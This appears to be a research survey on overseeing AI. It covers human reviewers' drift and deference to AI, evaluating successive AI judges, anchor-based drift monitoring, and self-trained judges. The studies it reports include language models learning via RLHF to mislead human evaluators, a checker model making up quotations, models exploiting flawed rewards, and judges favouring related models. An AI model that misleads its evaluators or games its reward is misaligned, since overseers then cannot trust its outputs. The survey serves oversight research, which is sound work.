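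Neither experiment shows whether people rely on AI more as time passes, but they might if the AI improves and checking it turns up fewer errors. A reviewer will often find a mistake when the AI is wrong on one question in four, but most checks will find nothing when it is wrong on one in a hundred. Testers can measure reliance by tracking how often reviewers accept wrong AI advice and how often they reject right advice. If the first rate rises while the second falls, the reviewers are deferring more. They are then becoming less useful as a check on the AI, even if their average accuracy improves.

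### When the work changes and the reviewer doesn't

A reviewer's error rate can also rise because the supervised system has learned to make more convincing mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small language models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote programs. They trained both with automatic rewards that stood in for human approval. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of that task and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests.

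Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
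| Stories, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the training, the models were barely more accurate, but human evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

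Later work casts doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary feedback training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so training could mainly teach the model to sound convincing.

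When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the other two set-ups or repeat the human evaluation. They report that the original team defended the limits on the reward model's information as deliberate, meant to resemble real human evaluation.

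The error rates in the table are still a fair record of how people responded to those outputs, but they are poor evidence of how large the effect would be when a model can find the right answer. The faulty set-up does resemble the situation scalable oversight is meant for, where whoever gives the reward can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Even there, the result is fragile. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

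### Losing the skill to work without AI

The best-known measurement of declining skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

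The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study that did not compare these centres with others that never introduced the tool, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. But they could not adjust for every difference between the groups, and for more than a third of the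 patients they didn't know the reason for referral.

A detection rate also doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, arguably the more important figure, didn't change. The study can't separate lost skill from lower effort on days when the tool was off. Yuichi Mori, a co-author, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

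AI can improve doctors' performance while they use it, even though their unassisted skill may be declining. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the tool is always available, the assisted rate may be what matters. But a person whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes needs the unassisted skill. An organisation can monitor that skill by having reviewers judge a random share of the work without AI.

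### How to monitor human reviewers

Organisations that depend on human judgement have several ways to check it, and each detects something different.

*Seeded items* are cases with known answers that testers mix into ordinary work without telling reviewers which they are. Airport security systems, for example, add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Seeded items can reveal a fall in accuracy whatever its cause, but testers need about 200 planted errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in the share a reviewer catches. If all the seeded items come from last year's model, reviewers may keep catching those errors while missing the more convincing ones that this year's model makes.

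*Blind re-marking*, in which reviewers judge old work again without seeing the earlier verdicts, separates a change in the reviewers from a change in the work. Suppose the approval rate has fallen from 70% to 61%, and reviewers re-mark 200 old patches, of which they originally approved 140. They now reject 24 of those and approve 6 that they rejected before, which leaves 122 approvals, or 61%. The patches are the same, so the reviewers have become stricter, though re-marking can't show which set of verdicts was right. If 15 verdicts had changed in each direction, ordinary inconsistency could explain them.

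In *double reading*, two people judge the same case independently, as radiologists do in many breast-screening programmes, and a third may settle disagreements. This catches individual slips and shows when one reviewer drifts from the others, but it can't detect drift that all the reviewers share. It misses more of this shared drift when reviewers take AI advice. Two reviewers who are each 85% accurate, with independent errors, agree on 74.5% of yes/no cases. If both start following the same AI assistant, which is right 80% of the time, they agree on every case but their accuracy falls to 80%.

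A different approach is to give more weight to the people who do best on questions with known answers. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the standard method, often called the classical model, for panels of experts who estimate uncertain quantities. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were right would do at least this badly by chance. With 20 questions:

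| Where the 20 true answers fell (lowest to highest range) | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 |

The third expert was sure of ranges that missed the truth half the time, so their opinion gets almost no weight. Cooke's method multiplies this calibration score by another that rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise score well with ranges too wide to be useful. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The method detects misplaced confidence, which measuring accuracy alone can miss, and repeating it with fresh questions would show whether someone's confidence has become less trustworthy.

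### Informed or persuaded?

Suppose a reviewer is about to reject a patch as unsafe, but approves it after a newer AI assistant argues that it is safe. The approval alone doesn't show whether the reviewer learned something true or was persuaded by a more skilled arguer.

Asking reviewers to explain their judgments won't show whether they are improving or drifting, because people who have been misled can also give reasons. In the study by Wen and colleagues, one evaluator agreed with a wrong answer and cited its statistics, which the model had made up.

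Testers can use questions with known answers to compare how far people move towards the AI's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. Someone who is only persuaded moves equally far in both cases. In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, the average shift towards the AI's original answer was 1.51 in log-odds when that answer was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. A person who started out 50% confident in the AI's answer would end at about 82% in the first case and 69% in the second. The conversations informed people, but they also made wrong answers more believable. Some of the difference may not be due to the participants' judgement, because the chatbot sometimes argued for the correct answer after first giving the wrong one.

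This comparison gets harder as the AI improves. If a new assistant is wrong on 2% of questions, testers need about 2,500 questions with known answers to see how people react to 50 natural mistakes.

Even without knowing the right answers, testers can learn something about reviewers' accuracy by having the AI argue opposite sides to two equal groups. Suppose it tells one group that a patch is safe, and 80% agree. It tells the other that the same patch is unsafe, and 75% agree. If the patch is safe, 80% of the first group and 25% of the second are right, an average of 52.5%. If it is unsafe, the average is 47.5%. Either way, the reviewers do about as well as a coin flip. If most people in both groups had reached the same verdict, the AI's choice of side would matter much less, though that verdict could still be wrong. As with the agent score difference, the AI defends a falsehood only because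 testers told it to.

Other observations bear on a single reviewer's change of mind:

| Test | If the AI informed the reviewer | If it only persuaded the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how the program will behave on inputs the AI didn't mention | Predictions are mostly right | Predictions are no better than before |
| Read a version of the argument with a crucial step broken | Notices, or becomes less confident | Stays about as confident |
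| Judge similar patches later without AI | More accurate than before | No more accurate than before |

None of these is decisive. An assistant could also teach a reviewer several true, relevant facts but leave out the one that matters. The reviewer might then pass every test in the table and still be wrong about the patch, so someone else has to look for what the assistant omitted.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing decision-makers' understanding directly. Before approving an AI system, a decision-maker would have to show that they can reason through the argument for its safety, explain it, predict how it would change if the facts changed, challenge it and revise it. Suggested tests include defending the argument without AI help and responding to a plausible but flawed AI output.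 The decision-maker would also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it.

A small team tried the method over 12 weeks, using a fictional robotics company that wanted to adopt an AI coding agent. Writing the statements made team members admit to gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the safety argument. But the team designed the tests and never ran them, so there is no evidence yet that people who pass make better decisions. Passing also wouldn't show that the safety argument is true, because a person can understand a false argument very well.

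No one can understand every part of a complex system, so Barrett and colleagues let decision-makers rely on other people's understanding if they can justify doing so. They don't say what justification would be enough when a chief executive relies on a head of technology, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. If those engineers rely on an AI system that understands the problem better than they do, nobody in the company can defend that part of the argument without help. Their main reason to trust the AI on it would then be the AI's record on questions that people could check.

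## What changes when one AI judge replaces another?

AI judges are easier to compare than human reviewers because a tester can give the old and new versions the same items as often as necessary, and neither version retains its earlier verdicts.

Zhang and Yang ran the most detailed of these comparisons. They used 348 machine-learning research proposals based on papers submitted to conferences between 2022 and 2026. Human reviewers had already scored each proposal's soundness and identified flaws in many of them. Old and new versions of three open models (Qwen, Gemma and Mistral-Small) then scored the proposals with the same prompt. Zhang and Yang downloaded the models, so they knew that no provider had altered them between runs. They collected 14,882 replies, including those from two later pairs of commercial models, and fixed their main analyses in advance.

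The table measures differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average score | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.11 SD stricter (not significant) | 0.45 SD more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed proposals | 1.88 → 3.17 SD | 1.00 → 3.92 SD | 0.73 → 0.24 SD |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |
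| Share that changed when the same version scored twice (old, new) | 24%, 29% | 24%, 11% | 38%, 3% |

Whether a newer judge would be stricter or more lenient was unpredictable, though many people expect newer judges to be stricter. Two of these three became more lenient. Of the commercial pairs, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro was more lenient than V4 Flash.

The last row shows that much of the turnover in the top 30% is noise. Zhang and Yang estimate that the new version added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. These estimates don't quite fit the table, because they imply total turnover of about 52% for Gemma and 34% for Mistral. Tied scores may explain part of the mismatch. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its "top 30%" depended mostly on how the program broke ties. For comparison, picking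 30% of the proposals at random would have changed about 70% of the old selection.

### Three failures and three remedies

A new version can change the offset, the weights or the final conversion in Zhang and Yang's scoring formula, and each change calls for a different remedy. Suppose an old judge gave three patches scores of 4, 5 and 7:

| | Old score | The scale moves | The order changes | The judge stops discriminating |
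|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Patch B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Patch C | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| **What to do** | | Convert the old scores (here, add 1) | Rescore old items with the new judge, or keep the old judge | Don't use the new judge |

The change between the Qwen versions was mostly a shift in the scoring scale. A conversion fitted to 40 proposals typically removed about three-quarters of the average difference between the versions. But even a conversion fitted to the whole pool reduced the spread of the differences on individual proposals by only about 7%. Converted scores are therefore suitable for comparing averages, but not for predicting the new judge's score on a particular proposal.

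Gemma 4 ranked the proposals in a different order from Gemma 3. It was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third, 0.20 SD more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 SD more lenient on the best third, so the changes nearly cancel out in the average. They also look like an improvement, since Gemma 4's scores matched the reviewers' soundness scores better than the other five judges' scores did (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.29 to 0.35). A change in order is a good reason not to mix old and new scores, but it doesn't show that the new judge is worse.

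Mistral-Small 3.2 stopped distinguishing between proposals and gave nearly all of them the same score. A developer who read its reviews might not have noticed, because it wrote specific comments on each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list flaws, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones (8.75 against 8.0 on average), which its predecessor did not do. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores. On a separate set of 48 short programs, half of them with a planted bug, the new version distinguished good code from bad almost as well as the old one. The failure depended on the combination of model, prompt and task, so a test on code would have missed it.

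### Why the same facts didn't produce the same scores

A newer judge might score differently because it has more knowledge. For example, Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of the proposals it was asked about, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. If knowledge caused the gap between their scores, giving both versions the same information should shrink it.

Zhang and Yang tried this on 128 proposals with the Qwen and Gemma judges. Another model extracted about six neutral facts from each proposal, such as which datasets it would use, and both versions received the same list. The gap between old and new shrank by only 0.06 SD, which could be due to chance, and the data rule out an effect of more than about 0.14 SD.

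They also tried a placebo, a list of general facts about the research area that revealed nothing about the proposal. For Qwen, the gap was 0.32 SD with no list, 0.24 with the real facts and 0.15 with the placebo. Gemma showed the same pattern. Any effect the lists had seems to come from the extra text itself rather than its content.

The experiment is a limited test because the neutral facts covered only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had found, by a rough word-matching measure. A second kind of list, drawn from the reviewers' comments, covered 29%. This list narrowed the gap for Qwen but had no such effect in a preregistered replication with Mistral. Nobody has yet tested whether two versions would agree if an expert told both of them everything that matters about a proposal.

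Another analysis suggests that successors do respond to different features of a proposal. A separate AI model compared the reasons the old and new versions gave for their scores. Among proposals whose score moved by at least one point, the two versions made essentially the same assessment in 46% of cases for Qwen, but only 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In most of the other cases, they cited different flaws. No person checked the model's classifications, and the analysis can't show whether the newly cited flaws were real.

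### Are newer judges more accurate?

Yang and colleagues compared AI judges' verdicts with human verdicts on which of two answers was better. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2, making 18 comparisons between neighbouring models across three datasets. After correction for multiple tests, the only significant gains came on two datasets, when Qwen3 4B replaced Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model of the same generation. On one of those two, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%.

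None of the nine comparisons between MiniMax releases was statistically significant, and accuracy never differed by more than 2.2 points. However, the comparisons could have missed a real difference. On one dataset of 419 items, if two releases disagreed on 12% of the items, the true gain would have to be almost 5 points for an 80% chance of detecting it, even without the correction. The newest release was still clearly biased by the order of the two answers. Swapping them changed 14.7% of its verdicts, the highest rate among the four releases, though well below the 32% for the smallest Qwen3 model.

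In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found larger changes in a preregistered study of essay marking. Twelve AI judges, including five pairs of older and newer models, each scored 977 essays three times. The essays were written in Portuguese as practice for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam.

| Replacement | Change in average score (scale of 0 to 1,000) | Agreement with human scores | Correlation with human scores |
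|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 → 0.25 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | −71 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

Agreement rose in two cases, fell in two and showed no clear change in one. These results contradicted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which strictness changes while agreement stays the same.

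Sonnet 4.6 was much worse than Sonnet 4.5 on agreement with human scores, but no worse and perhaps slightly better on correlation with them. Agreement falls when a judge is too strict on every essay. Uniform strictness doesn't affect correlation, which measures whether the judge gave higher scores to the essays that people scored higher. Someone who applies a fixed pass mark should care about agreement, while someone who picks the best essays should care more about correlation.

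If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years of equally good essays, its students would appear to have got 133 points worse. Calibrating each version on 100 essays with human scores removes this false decline on average, and the remaining error is within about 13 points in 95% of cases. A calibrated judge can still be inaccurate. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before calibration. After calibration, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

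Partway through Sunkavalli's study, the provider cut off access to Sonnet 4, so that model never marked the English essays. A developer who waits until after a switch to compare two judges may no longer have access to the old one.

### Did the judge change, or the system?

Providers can also change a judge without telling anyone. If a company uses an AI judge to monitor an AI assistant and the scores fall, either the assistant got worse or the judge got stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell which, using an anchor set, a fixed set of items that successive judges score so that their verdicts can be compared.

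1. Before monitoring begins, people score the anchors, and so does the judge. The average difference between the judge's scores and theirs is the usual gap.
2. During monitoring, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor after every few ordinary items. The anchors never change, so a decline in the assistant can't affect their scores. Only a change in the judge can.
3. Each rescored anchor updates a running bet that the judge has become stricter. The bet starts at 1 and is multiplied each time by 1 + *s* × (usual gap − current gap), where *s* is a stake chosen before seeing the new score. Another bet covers the possibility that the judge has become more lenient.
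4. If any bet reaches a threshold, the anchors raise an alarm. A separate monitor raises its own alarm if the assistant's scores fall.
5. If the anchors raise an alarm first, or soon enough after the main monitor, the verdict is that the judge changed. If the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchors stay quiet for a set number of items (the guard window), the verdict is that the assistant changed.

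For example, suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the judge matches people on average, so the usual gap is 0. An update then makes the judge 0.2 stricter. With a stake of 0.5, each anchor multiplies the bet by 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1, so the bet passes 100 after 49 anchors. With one anchor for every five ordinary items, that takes 245 items. The stricter judge also lowers the assistant's scores, so the main monitor might raise a false alarm after 150 items. With a guard window of 300 items, the company waits until item 450 before blaming the assistant. The anchor alarm goes off at item 245, so the company correctly blames the judge.

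The bets limit false alarms. If the judge hasn't changed, the multipliers average 1, so the chance that a bet *ever* reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. Li's main experiment used ten bets, one for each direction on each of five scoring criteria, so the total risk of a false alarm was at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasted. The common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation has no such limit, and in Li's simulations it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing changed.

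Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 items. When the judge received a stricter scoring prompt, the method correctly reported a change in the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 120 on summaries. In half of those runs, the assistant had also got worse. The method is designed to report only the judge's change in such cases, because a changed judge can't provide trustworthy evidence about the assistant. A decline in the assistant could therefore go unreported until someone recalibrates the judge.

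The company also needs enough anchors. In another test, with a guard window of 50 items, 200 anchors and a check after every five items, the method never attributed a change in the judge to the assistant. With 50 anchors and a check after every 20 items, it made this mistake in 48 of 60 runs, because the main monitor raised its false alarm long before the anchors could reveal the change.

The method tracks only the average gap, so it could miss a change like Gemma's, where a judge becomes stricter on weak work and more lenient on strong work. A judge that moves closer to the human scores can also set off an alarm, so an alarm doesn't show that the judge got worse.

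A judge can become less reliable even if it and the anchors stay the same. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that a fixed judge may agree less with people when the mix of cases changes. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that most judges trained on today's models' answers have difficulty with later models' answers. Old anchors can't reveal either problem, because the judge still scores them as well as before.

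### Auditing a judge before the switch

If a developer knows that a replacement is coming, it can test the new judge before relying on it. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls:

1. **Choose the anchors.** They use 48 items from the same kind of work the judge will score: 12 that are known to be sound, 12 that are known to be flawed, and 24 ordinary ones. If both versions score each anchor twice, that makes 192 calls.
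2. **Check that the new judge discriminates.** If it gives more than half the items the same score, or its average scores for sound and flawed items are less than 0.30 SD apart, don't use it.
3. **Check the order.** If the two versions' rankings match each other less well than each version's rankings match its own on a second run, rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
4. **Check the pass mark.** If more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions differ, use the anchors to convert the old scores.

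The order matters because each remedy works only if the new judge has passed the earlier checks. In the second step, the share of identical scores is a more dependable signal than the gap between scores for sound and flawed items. Mistral's gap was so close to the threshold that it didn't reveal the problem in about half of the resampled sets of anchors, but 93% of its scores were identical, which clearly showed the problem.

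Zhang and Yang ran the audit on the two commercial pairs, which they had not used to set the thresholds, and in both cases found a working judge whose scores needed conversion. For GPT-5.5, they then scored 220 more proposals with both versions. The versions disagreed on 32.7% of accept-or-reject decisions, and a conversion based on the anchors cut this to 19.1%.

These tests did not include the third step. Taken literally, that step would have required rescoring the old items, because the two GPT versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.85 with each other, while each version's correlation with itself was 0.89 or higher. It would have required the same for Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. A check that every replacement fails is little use for telling them apart, so the step probably needs a margin for small differences.

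*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) also recommends rerunning a fixed audit set whenever the provider, model version or settings change, and pausing or going back to the old version if reliability drops. In Sunkavalli's data, rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts with a probability of at least 86%. The smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

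### What the anchors can miss

The shift measured on anchors can differ from the shift on ordinary work. Gemma 4 was 0.30 SD stricter than its predecessor on the anchors but only 0.11 SD stricter on the larger pool. For GPT-5.5, the shift was smaller on the anchors (0.45 SD) than on the pool (0.73 SD). Converting scores can even increase the difference between judges. Gemma 3 had given every anchor a score between 6 and 8, which left too little variation to show how its scores related to Gemma 4's. A conversion based on 24 of these anchors increased the average difference on other proposals from 0.06 SD to 0.74 SD. Developers should therefore confirm the result on a random sample of ordinary items.

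Zhang and Yang also studied only five replacements. The three they examined most closely used models with 24 to 31 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. In each replacement, both judges came from the same developer. When they treated judges from different families as replacements for one another, 40% to 77% of the top 30% changed, but they haven't tested the audit on such replacements.

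Anchors also depend on the people who labelled them. Suppose reviewers labelled 12 anchors "sound" but missed a real flaw in 3 of them. The old judge misses the same flaws and gives every anchor in the sound group a 7 and every one in the flawed group a 5, a gap of 2 points. The new judge gives the same scores, except that it notices the 3 missed flaws and gives those anchors a 5. Its average for the "sound" group falls to 6.5 and its gap to 1.5 points, so the better judge appears to be worse at telling sound work from flawed work. This becomes more likely as judges become more capable than the people who label the anchors.

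Human labels can also go out of date. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two waves, always including the same control idea, and found that their ratings of it changed. New labels can bring the anchors up to date, but both judges must then be compared against the same labels. Otherwise, a change in the human standard will look like a change in the judge.

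The check for identical scores doesn't depend on labels. If the anchors clearly differ in quality, a judge that gives 93% of them the same score isn't fit to rank them, regardless of who is right about individual items.

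## Do AI judges improve when they are trained on their own judgements?

An AI judge can change without its maker releasing a new version if developers train it on its own verdicts. The model writes several answers to a question, judges them, and learns to write more like the one it rated highest. The new model then writes and judges the next set, so each round's judge is trained on the previous judge's verdicts.

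If training a model on its own judgements improves its judgement as well as its answers, the model can give its successor better feedback than it received. Otherwise, it may only get better at producing answers that it wrongly rates highly. Telling these outcomes apart requires correct answers obtained independently of the model's judgements.

### Self-rewarding and meta-rewarding models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 2 70B, an open model, on its own judgements of its answers. They first trained it on human data: 3,200 example answers and 1,630 example judgements whose rankings matched those of people. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times. Training then made the answer with the highest average score more likely and the one with the lowest less likely.

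Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.9% of these comparisons after training on the human data, then 15.4% and 20.4% after one and two rounds of judging itself. They report that its rankings of answers also moved closer to human rankings. But its answers didn't improve in areas such as mathematics and logical reasoning, which suggests the model mostly learned to make better use of what it already knew. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement in judging to level off eventually.

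*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a way to train a model's judging directly. The model also acts as a "meta-judge", comparing pairs of its own judgements and picking the more accurate one. The researchers trained on the answers whose scores varied most, because the judge was most uncertain about those. They compared this method with ordinary self-rewarding on Llama 3 8B. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length.

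| After round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Self-rewarding had almost stopped helping by the fourth round, while meta-rewarding still produced gains. However, the researchers trained the model's judging only in the first two rounds. Most of the final difference between the two methods appeared in the fourth round, when the model was learning only to write better answers. The table therefore gives little evidence about how long a judge can keep improving from its own judgements.

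Other models trained on their own judgements got worse sooner. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a version of Llama 3 8B that judged its own answers had win rates of 20.3%, 21.8% and 16.9% over three rounds of training. The researchers used the same prompts in every round, which they think may have contributed to the fall.

### RecurSE: when to stop

*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studied a judge that learns from a copy of itself. The judge makes eight attempts at assessing each answer against a list of criteria, each time giving its reasoning and a yes/no verdict on every criterion. The copy, called the checker, reads each attempt and scores the judging from 0 to 4. Training favours the attempts with above-average scores, and the checker is updated to match the judge after every step. The reward does not use the correct verdicts.

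The judge and the checker need different answer formats. Suppose the checker also answered yes or no to questions such as whether the judge had assessed a criterion correctly, and each yes raised the reward. Any training that made the judge answer yes more often would also make the checker do so, and the reward could rise without any improvement in judging. When Liu and colleagues tried this, the reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 but accuracy hardly changed. When the checker gave a score from 0 to 4 instead, the reward rose from 0.48 to 0.66 and accuracy rose by about 6 points.

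To decide when to stop, they set aside 100 prompts with about 250 difficult criteria. An AI model proposed the correct verdicts and people verified them. Every ten steps, Liu and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy on this holdout, *A*, and the checker's average error as a share of its scale, *e*. They combined the two:

index = (*A* + 2(1 − *e*)) ÷ 3

The checker's error is counted twice because training depends on the difference between two of its scores, and both can be wrong. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B. The index is calculated from the two rows above it.

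| | Untrained | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on the holdout | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Checker's average error (0–4 scale) | 1.64 | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| **Index** | **0.60** | **0.74** | **0.70** |
| All criteria for the same 100 prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Medical answers | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| Expert professional tasks | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
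| Summaries (correlation with human ratings) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

After about step 130 of training, the judge kept improving on the difficult criteria but got worse on every other test, and it ended up scoring below the untrained model on three of them. By then the checker was giving high scores to mediocre reasoning and sometimes made up quotations to justify those scores.

A developer who tracked only the judge's accuracy on the holdout would have stopped at step 180, when the judge was worse than the untrained model on two of the four outside benchmarks (the last four rows). A developer who used the index would have stopped at step 130, when the judge was better on all four. The human-verified verdicts were useful mainly because they also revealed the checker's mistakes. On a second model, Gemma 4, both rules gave the same step, so the extra measurement made no difference.

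One hundred prompts is a small sample for this purpose. The 95% interval for the index at step 130 runs from 0.69 to 0.80, which includes its value at step 200. Still, when Liu and colleagues repeated the selection on three different subsets, each containing two-thirds of the prompts, they selected step 130 or 140 every time.

Accuracy on the outside benchmarks rose by 0.9 to 3.7 percentage points at the chosen step for all three trained models. These gains are smaller than Qwen3.5-9B's 12.9-point gain on the holdout, but they are better evidence because the outside benchmarks were not used to choose when to stop training. Liu and colleagues also used the improved judge to choose preferred answers for training a model three times its size. That model started at 80.9% on graduate-level science questions and reached 81.5% with the improved judge's choices, but fell to 79.0% with the untrained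 judge's.

It is less clear that the checker has to change along with the judge. The judge reached only 62.7% on the holdout with a frozen copy of the untrained model as checker, but 73.1% with a larger fixed model. The judge with the larger checker did slightly better than the self-trained one on summaries and on choosing between answers, but much worse on medical answers (79.8%). It also deteriorated less when training continued, with its medical score falling 0.1 points between its best step and the last, compared with 3.0 points for the self-trained judge.

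### Exploiting a flawed score

The decline after step 130 resembles a pattern that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller "proxy" models to imitate it. When they selected answers with high proxy scores, or trained a model to produce them, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

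In the simplest case, the system generates many answers and keeps the one with the best proxy score. If *d* measures how far this selection moves the answers away from the original model's, the change in the true score is roughly

*d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at *d* = α/β. A developer who sees only the proxy score can't tell when the peak has passed.

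A common example of such a flaw is AI judges' tendency to prefer long answers. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that after three rounds of training with no penalty for length, a model's answers were about three times as long as GPT-4's. Its win rate was only 12% after adjusting for length, far below the unadjusted figure. The meta-rewarding researchers avoided this by choosing the shortest of the answers with near-top scores. They also had to filter out very long judgements, because the meta-judge preferred those too.

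A flawed score can also reward wrong answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school maths problems, using the model's own verdicts as the reward and suppressing its step-by-step reasoning. The judge accepted 72% of answers before training and 94% after, but the share that was correct stayed at 20%. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted wrong answers. Requiring all three families to agree still let through 55% of the errors.

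Zhou attributes this to judges rating how plausible an answer looks once they have seen it. A reward designed to remove the influence of the displayed answer kept false acceptances at zero throughout training. Asking the judge to recompute the answer, using a stronger judge, and training against the whole panel each failed to solve the problem.

The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed 1 − accuracy, because a judge can't accept more than 100% of answers. At 20% accuracy, the largest possible gap is 80 points, and Zhou observed 74. The risk is therefore greatest on tasks where the model is usually wrong, which may include the tasks people most need help overseeing.

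### Favouring related models and inheriting traits

A self-trained judge also evaluates answers written by itself or by a model trained on its verdicts. In *Preference Leakage*, Dawei Li and colleagues (2025) tested a similar relationship by training student models on text from different large models, then using those large models as judges. The judges tended to favour students trained on text the judges had generated. A developer could mistake this preference for progress, because each round of training may make the new model's answers more like those the judge prefers. Goel and colleagues' finding that judges favour models with similar mistakes points to the same risk.

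Training can also pass on traits that nobody would notice in the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

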